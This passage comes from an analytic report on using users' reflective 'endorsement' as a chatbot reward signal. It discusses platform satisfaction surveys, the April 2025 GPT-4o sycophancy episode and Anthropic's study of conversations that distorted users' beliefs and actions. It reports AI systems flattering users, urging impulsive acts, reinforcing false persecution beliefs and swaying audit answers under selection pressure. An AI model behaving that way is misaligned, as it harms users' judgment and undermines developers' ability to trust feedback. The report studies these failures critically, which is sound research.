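This is stricter than the weighted sum. Suppose Ruth's scores from the first example are probabilities, so that opening a new topic at bedtime has an E of 0.9 and a J of 0.3, and letting her go has an E of 0.5 and a J of 0.8. Opening a new topic gets no reward, letting her go gets a reward of 0.4, and there is no weight for the developer to set too low. But the formula also rewards persuasion more. If the chatbot raises J for opening a new topic to 0.8, the reward for doing so becomes 0.72, which is 1.8 times the reward for letting her go. Under the weighted sum with w at 0.6, it would be only about 1.2 times as large.

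Christakopoulou and colleagues tested the new recommender for over a month against one trained on engagement alone. Five-star answers rose by 0.48 per cent, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89 per cent. Users also dismissed 3.03 per cent fewer items, although the satisfaction predictor had not used dismissals. These gains are small, but they come from a live system that kept learning from new data throughout the test. The academic experiments had no such system. Still, the new recommender could only choose what to show, like the recommenders in those experiments.

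Rewards like these also can't show whether a person has spent too much time in conversation. If Ruth gave every conversation four stars, all 52 hours she spent that month would count as valued time.

### Surveys about items and surveys about lives

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Five of the platforms were already using surveys about single items to train predictive models. An endorsement check is a different kind of survey, one about a user's overall experience. Platforms mostly use such surveys to evaluate product changes, and workshop participants found little public information on using them to select content.

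One reason is that answers about overall experience barely change. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. Even large changes to ranking typically shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A company needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of that size. If 2 per cent of people answer, it has to ask more than 300,000 people per group, which is possible for Facebook but not for the developer of a small companion app.

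Answers about single items have the opposite problem, because users approve of nearly everything. Workshop participants found it hard to get ratings other than four or five on a five-point scale, and Cunningham and colleagues call "worth your time" a low bar. YouTube at one point offered mostly superlatives as answer choices, up to "absolutely outstanding", to spread the ratings out. Several platforms had also tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers agreed with quality measures they already used. Choosing the wording this way gives a company some control over what its users appear to endorse.

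### What companies ask in 2025 and 2026

YouTube still relies on surveys, which its help page lists among the signals behind recommendations. According to Search Engine Journal, Todd Beaupré of YouTube told an interviewer in 2025 that the company wants to know how viewers feel about the time they are spending. Meta, Facebook's parent company, still describes "worth your time" surveys on its transparency page, but its newer work uses other questions.

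In *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta describes surveying users in Facebook's short-video feed about how well a video matches their interests. Meta trains a small model to predict their answers and gives videos with high predicted ratings a "modest boost" in the ranking. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

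The Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows users a satisfaction questionnaire during playback, once they have watched seven seconds or half of the video. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) train the ranking model on the answers as they arrive, instead of first building a separate predictor. Their method gives the survey data its own set of parameters so that the much larger volume of click and watch-time data does not outweigh it. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies a similar approach to AI summaries in search results, using interaction logs and explicit satisfaction scores to predict how satisfied people are with them.

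Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), another team at Meta, looked for the survey question that best predicts whether people come back. *Retentive Relevance* compared three questions in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. A model using only behaviour predicted with 78 per cent accuracy whether a user would return the next day. Adding answers to the "worth your time" question left the accuracy at 78 per cent, but adding answers about how likely the user was to return for similar posts raised it to 83 per cent. The team then built the question about returning into the ranking.

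| Survey | What it asks | When | How the company judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou | Are you satisfied with this video? | During the video | Agreement with behaviour, then live tests |
| Facebook Reels | How well does it match your interests? | In the feed, after viewing | Survey ratings, engagement and retention |
| *Retentive Relevance* | How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | Immediately after a video | Next-day return, then live tests |
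| Proposed endorsement check | How well does your month of use match your goals? | Away from use | Nobody has deployed it in this form |

The question about returning is a poor substitute for an endorsement check, which is supposed to identify people who return and wish they didn't. On any evening, Ruth would truthfully say she was "very likely" to come back for more conversations like this one, and an unwilling addict would say the same about a drug. Bakhshi and colleagues say that a 14-day test does not establish any longer-run value to users. The "worth your time" question failed to improve the prediction, but that is a reason to drop it only if the aim is to predict return.

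### How a judgment gets lost on the way

Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and users click on fewer than 2 per cent of the questionnaires, which leaves less than one answer for every 10,000 views. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found at Google that more satisfied people are more likely to respond, so they are over-represented among the answers.

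If half of all users are satisfied, and 3 per cent of satisfied users answer a survey but only 1 per cent of the others do, three quarters of the answers will be favourable. Google's remedy is to predict each user's chance of answering and give more weight to answers from people who rarely respond. In this example, an answer from someone with a 1 per cent chance would count three times as much as one from someone with a 3 per cent chance, which would bring the favourable share back to half. When Google tried the method live, dissatisfying experiences fell, mostly among users with low response rates.

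The correction works only to the extent that the two kinds of user behave differently in the logs. If Ruth behaves exactly like a contented user but ignores the form out of embarrassment, the model estimates the same chance of answering for both and doesn't correct for her missing response. Someone who deleted the app in disgust never sees the form.

The predictor can also reintroduce the engagement data that the survey was meant to correct. The models behind both of Meta's new surveys take predictions of engagement, such as the probability of a like, among their inputs. This helps when data are scarce, but it limits what the predictor can learn about people whose judgment and behaviour disagree. Suppose 90 per cent of people who talk to a chatbot for twelve hours a week score their use 8, and the other 10 per cent score it 3. A predictor given only the hours predicts 7.5 for all of them,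 and the system treats Ruth as satisfied. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation in the answers.

Kuaishou's evidence that its questionnaire is valid raises a similar concern. Li and colleagues found that people who clicked "satisfied" also engaged more than usual with the video, and those who clicked "dissatisfied" engaged less. This is reassuring if the concern is careless answers. But a question whose answers always matched engagement would add no information, and a company that kept only such questions would discard the ones Ruth could use to object.

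Most platforms survey users as close to the experience as possible. Bakhshi and colleagues asked immediately so that people would not have to rely on memory. Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, instead presented it as an advantage that Facebook's surveys mostly took place outside the immediate reaction to a post. Some platforms ask about the previous session at the start of the next one. This leaves hours or days between use and the question, but it reaches people just after they have opened the app, when the urge to use it may be strongest.

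### Who sets the weight

A company that has collected good survey answers still has to decide how much weight to give them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms often want the ranking weights that maximise long-term retention. A platform with that goal gives survey answers weight only to the extent that they predict which users will stay.

A patient company can profit from listening to complaints, because people who dislike what they see eventually leave. When YouTube began to demote videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had overtaken that of a comparison group. When Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters, they were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

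The mechanism fails when a want brings people back despite their complaints. Ruth disapproves of her evenings but has not missed one in weeks. If the developer chose w to maximise retention, it would find that her disapproval does not predict whether she returns, and it would have no commercial reason to give that disapproval any weight.

Facebook Reels may well have improved people's feeds by matching their interests better, but engagement also rose by 5.2 per cent. A survey reward that raises engagement is probably not correcting for much overuse. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, by contrast, recommending what people would ideally read reduced the share who chose to read it.

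### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI developers have a simpler source of stated judgments than platforms do: the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. OpenAI added this feedback as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

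In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models on many reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Its early assessment was that several changes in one model update, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

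OpenAI did not publish the weights, but a small example shows how adding a signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the predicted thumbs rating is 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the developer adds the predicted rating to the main score with a weight above 0.25, the flattering reply wins.

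OpenAI's tests before the launch did not include one for sycophancy, and they did not catch the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it because of their response. The company measures such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by how much people use the model. A model that has learned to earn approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, so the users' response was not an independent check on training that had used the same kind of feedback.

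The episode is stronger evidence against relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than against endorsement checks. People rate a reply seconds after reading it. In its first statement, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Asking users later about a month of use might have revealed problems that the ratings missed. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including the model's use of memory, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is consistent with what Williams and colleagues had found with simulated users the year before. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

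Most of the changes OpenAI announced concern how it decides to release a model. It said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to refine its training to steer models away from sycophancy, but it still described user ratings as often useful and did not promise to stop training on them.

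### Aims and documented practice

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said its goal for ChatGPT was to help people explore ideas, make decisions or envision possibilities. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it said it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It also said it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign of usefulness, but these two measures conflict in Ruth's case.

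Anthropic comes closer to the language of endorsement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It accepts a person's reliance on Claude if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. We return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

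Neither statement commits the company to asking users what they endorse when they aren't using the product. OpenAI's April 2025 account describes a reward based on immediate ratings. Anthropic uses its constitution in training, but a model that learns from it has to estimate what a person would endorse. One advantage over an endorsement check is that when the reward is based on an estimate, the model gains nothing by changing Ruth's actual answer. The risk is that the estimate is wrong and nobody finds out unless someone also asks her.

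### Keeping the check out of training

A developer could use the endorsement questions only as an audit and never train on the answers. Training adjusts a model many thousands of times in whatever direction raises the reward, so it can produce a way of talking to Ruth that no engineer thought of. If her Sunday answers never enter the reward, the model isn't rewarded for changing them, and they stay more informative.

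An audit does not remove every influence on users' answers. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warmth made chatbots seem more like friends. Warmth could also make users more lenient in an audit, even if training never rewarded leniency.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a platform can pursue a measure: the ranking formula, decisions to launch features, comparisons over six to twelve months with users who did not get the new features, and company-wide goals. If a platform uses endorsement to decide which features to launch instead of how to rank content, it still selects for endorsement, but less strongly and less obviously.

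Suppose a developer trains ten versions of Ruth's chatbot, and two independent factors affect their scores on the audit's 10-point scale. How well they serve users varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and how far they sway users' verdicts varies with a standard deviation of 0.4. If the developer releases the highest-scoring version, it will score about 0.77 points above average. About 0.28 points of this will come from better service and 0.49 from influence, even though no version was trained to influence users. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Five rounds of such selection, each starting from the last winner, would add about 2.5 points of influence.

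The developer could instead use the audit as a veto, rejecting only the worst-scoring tenth of versions and choosing among the rest for unrelated reasons. The average gain from influence per round then falls to about 0.06 points. But the gain in service falls in the same proportion, to about 0.04, so the developer gives up most of the improvement the audit could have brought.

The Google recommender shows how choosing between designs by a measure can favour one because it fits the measure. Christakopoulou and colleagues judged their live tests partly with a second satisfaction model, which had different inputs and a different structure from the one in the reward. They kept it out of the reward for practical reasons, not to protect it as a measure. One of their training methods did better than another in live tests, and they suspect this was because it resembled the method used to train the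 second model. That resemblance is unrelated to how well the method serves users, and neither method was trained on the second model.

Engineers can also optimise for the audit score by hand, without training on it. If they respond to a low score by adjusting the chatbot's manner until the score recovers, the chatbot may get better at earning approval without changing how Ruth spends her evenings. They would learn more by deciding beforehand which change in behaviour should accompany a better score, such as users ending conversations when they first say goodnight.

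An audit of a month's use also takes too long to inform launch tests, which usually last one or two weeks on the platforms that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It suits the longer comparisons, in which a random group of users keeps the old version for six months or more. To limit selection further, an outside body could hold the questions, change some of them each time and tell the developer only whether a version passed.

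## Records of real AI conversations on ratings, regret and continued belief

Nobody has deployed the full endorsement check, but some chatbot users judge their conversations without being asked. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, thank the chatbot for opening their eyes, or come back to complain that its advice has damaged a relationship. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such judgments in records from Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's Claude models. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

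### Three kinds of distortion

The study is about what Sharma and colleagues call situational disempowerment. A conversation disempowers a person in this sense to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. Suppose Ruth has quarrelled with her sister. The chatbot distorts her beliefs if it wrongly convinces her that her sister planned the quarrel. It distorts her value judgment if she values loyalty to her family but accepts its verdict that she owes her sister nothing. It distorts her action if she wants to make peace but sends a cold message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

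A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the study mostly measures disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, and whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses that power. The researchers call disempowerment "actualized" when the distortion has happened, which they infer from what users say later in the same conversation.

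### How the researchers counted without reading

The main sample contained 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models read them. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as coding requests, which left 110,233. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. If the rating was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred. It then described what happened in each conversation, a program grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The phrases in these summaries illustrate what users said but are not exact quotations.

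The researchers checked the severity ratings against a person's ratings of 50 conversations. The model chose the same level as the person 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe". For actualized distortion, the researchers had only a handful of true examples to check against. They argue that false alarms must be rare, since they would otherwise have noticed many while searching for those examples. They describe the results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

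According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgments and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion was much more common on personal subjects. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

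### Ratings with and without signs of harm

To see what users thought of these conversations, Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifiers on 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up.

| What is distorted | Actualized cases in the December sample | Thumbs-up rate where potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-up rate where distortion was actualized |
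|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

Users therefore tended to approve of conversations that could distort their judgment. The pattern held in every subject area, so it isn't only because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones. But timing could explain part of it. The thumbs-up rate for all conversations rose from about 74 per cent in late 2024 to about 83 per cent from June to October 2025, and the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion also rose. If all the potentially distorting conversations had come from the later months, their thumbs-up rate would have been about 3 points above the overall average even if nobody preferred them. The ratings are better evidence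 that users don't dislike such conversations than that they prefer them.

Users who give ratings are also a self-selected group, and a thumbs-up, like those in the GPT-4o episode, is an immediate reaction rather than a considered judgment.

The table's entries for value judgments look inconsistent because they come from different samples. The researchers found no actualized cases in the December conversations, but the user ratings came from the feedback data, where the classifier evidently flagged some conversations. When the researchers developed that classifier, they could not find a true example to test it on. The low rating therefore rests on an unstated number of conversations, flagged by a classifier that nobody had shown to work. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's article *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* both report the fall in ratings without mentioning that the case analysis found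 no actualized cases. The safest conclusion is that the study did not confirm any case in which a chatbot distorted someone's value judgment.

This is a serious gap, because an endorsement check is least able to detect changed standards. The study's definition also excludes the most worrying cases. The classifier counted a value distortion as actualized only if the user had adopted a value from the chatbot and later regretted or disowned it. If the user stood by the new value, the instructions classed the change as legitimate moral learning. In effect, the researchers used reflective endorsement to decide whether influence had been harmful, so their count would leave out someone like Mele's brainwashed Beth.

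### Regretted messages and lasting beliefs

The December rates imply about 270 conversations with actualized action distortion and about 720 with actualized belief distortion. Sharma and colleagues illustrate each kind by summarizing one group of about 50 cases.

In the first group, users had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, mostly to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. Many were then rejected or blocked, or ended up in a worse conflict. They often expressed regret at once, in words such as "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users disowned the messages much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving.

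In the second group, users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, for instance that intelligence agencies were watching them or that a dead person was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships or sent accusing messages because of these beliefs. They too suffered consequences, including lost money, legal trouble and isolation, but most continued to hold the beliefs.

The contrast suggests that later judgment corrects a harm when events reveal it and the person can still recognise what those events mean. A woman who is blocked an hour after sending a message has reason to think the message was a mistake, but one who believes her relatives are conspiring against her may take their silence as further proof. In one group of conversations with severe potential for belief distortion, users built theories of persecution and took every piece of evidence as confirmation.

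If this is right, hindsight is less reliable than the shopping experiments implied, because some false beliefs also explain the evidence against them. Suppose the chatbot has convinced Ruth that she sleeps badly only on nights when she ends their talk too early. A diary full of bad nights might then lead her to talk longer. Her values would be unchanged, but she would misread the evidence meant to help her.

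A reward based on endorsement could then favour the behaviour that misled people. Suppose everyone in the 720 belief cases scored the month 8 out of 10 and everyone in the 270 action cases scored it 2. The average would be about 6.4, higher than the 6 that Ruth gave to plain service in the earlier examples, because the believers' high scores would outweigh the regretful users' low ones.

### How much of the contrast comes from the definitions

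The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it appears because the classifier used different criteria for actions and beliefs. It counted an action as distorted only if the user both acted on the chatbot's influence and either regretted it or recognised that it did not reflect their own judgment. Someone who sent a message and was pleased with the result did not count. For beliefs, the classifier required only evidence that the user had adopted or deepened a false one, and regret was one of several possible signs. Regret was therefore bound to be common in the action group, whether or not it is common among people who send messages written by a chatbot.

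The ratings have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low ratings for actualized action distortion to the regret that often helped identify those cases. Ratings for distorted beliefs were probably raised in a similar way, because one sign of a distorted belief was thanking the chatbot for a revelation, and people who have just thanked a chatbot are likely to press thumbs-up.

In the December sample, about 13,000 conversations had moderate or severe potential to distort actions, and the 270 actualized cases are about 2 per cent of them. About 7,200 had moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. If users expressed regret in a fifth of the 720 actualized belief cases, that would also be 2 per cent of the conversations with that potential, and users in most of the 720 would still hold the belief. On this rough calculation, the published figures are compatible with regret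 being equally common after both kinds of influence.

Timing could also produce a contrast, because the researchers looked at each conversation separately and could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. Someone whose message is rejected can come back within minutes, but giving up a conspiracy theory may take months. By then the user may have started a new conversation, stopped using Claude or told a friend instead. Sharma and colleagues accept that, for reasons like these, their count of actualized cases is probably too low.

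Regret is also not always a reliable guide to the chatbot's influence. Someone who has just been rejected may blame the chatbot for a message she would have sent anyway. If the same message had won back her former partner, she might have called it exactly what she wanted to say. In these records, people mostly regret advice that turned out badly, and they say so while they are still upset. An endorsement check a week later could get a calmer answer, and it would also reach people whose messages had succeeded.

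The study shows that continued approval can coexist with serious harm. In a group of only about 50 cases, most users kept beliefs that had apparently led them to lose money or relationships. Developers therefore should not treat endorsement after the event as proof that a system has served someone well, although the study cannot show how often people endorse a system that has served them badly.

A better test would follow the same people over time. A developer could ask users who had taken advice from a chatbot to record what they did and believed, then question all of them, whatever the outcome, after a week and again after three months. The test would also need evidence that did not depend on the users' interpretation, such as a relative's account or a factual claim that someone else could check. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies covering several sessions, and they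 suggest that AI assistants could periodically check in with users. These check-ins would be safest if developers did not use the answers to reward the assistant.

### Users who object while they are using it

Some users came closer to Ruth's Sunday answer by objecting to their own use of the chatbot. The instructions for finding actualized action distortion included regret about depending on the AI, such as that of someone who keeps coming back although she knows she shouldn't. The published rate doesn't separate these cases from regretted messages, so we can't tell from it how many users resembled Ruth.

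The group summaries do contain some examples. In one group, users described Claude as the only one they could talk to, and about half said this was a problem but kept talking to Claude that way. In another, users kept asking for reassurance after promising to stop, and many acknowledged the habit was compulsive.

These people objected while they were using the chatbot, which fits Holton and Berridge's view that a strong want need not change a person's judgment. Levy could reply that users whose judgment had shifted would have had no objection to voice. Transcripts can't settle this without an answer from the same users at a calmer time, but they do show that some users object without waiting until then.

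A long washout could be especially hard on some of the people in these records. Some users rejected every other source of support, and actualized distortion was more common among people who were more attached to Claude. Before asking anyone to stop using the AI, a developer could, with users' permission, look for objections they had already expressed.

### A wish to leave the decision to someone else

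Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage distorting replies. Preference models supply the reward in RLHF.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a distorting reply, and they kept the 360 most likely to produce one. They sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and another model judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. To simulate training pressure, they drew a number of replies, kept the one that the preference model scored highest, and repeated this with larger numbers of replies. The share of distorting replies changed little as the number increased, which suggests that the preference model neither strongly favoured nor strongly opposed them. It was less favourable to such replies than the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably guard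 against them.

One published example shows how broadly the test defined disempowerment. A user with a report due says they are tired, haven't eaten and want the AI to "just decide". One reply instructs the user to eat, take a short break and work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but asks what sounds more doable. The judging model classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment, and the preference model scored it 0.838 and the second −0.139. Many people would prefer the first reply and still approve of it the next day. Sharma and colleagues add that the judging model was inconsistent and sometimes classed replies with identical advice differently only because one included a phrase such as "you know best".

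Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings may show the weakness of short-term feedback, but could also reflect a robust human desire to defer. They do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. Anthropic's summary also stresses that users asked for this guidance, with questions such as "what should I do?", and that Claude complied.

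*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, an ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users by Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), links people's patterns of use to the agency they feel they gain, which may be one reason people would endorse such deference. Someone who lets a chatbot plan her meals may feel freer to make decisions she cares about more. Her feeling could be mistaken, but a developer would need a reason to think so before overriding it.

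A high rating for a directive reply doesn't indicate a problem if people endorse their deference when they are away from the chatbot. Ruth might say on Sunday that she is glad to let the chatbot choose her dinner but wishes she had written to her sister herself. An endorsement check with separate questions for each kind of decision could record both answers, but a thumbs-up on each conversation would not show the difference.

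Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether the chatbot has cultivated the wish to defer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, including within personal subjects. This could be because use made people more inclined to hand over decisions, because users became more willing to discuss private matters, or because different people began to give ratings. To find out, a developer could ask new users which decisions they would be happy to hand over, then randomly assign them to a chatbot that readily makes decisions for them or to one that helps them decide. If the first group later wanted to hand over more decisions than the second, the chatbot would have helped to produce that wish.
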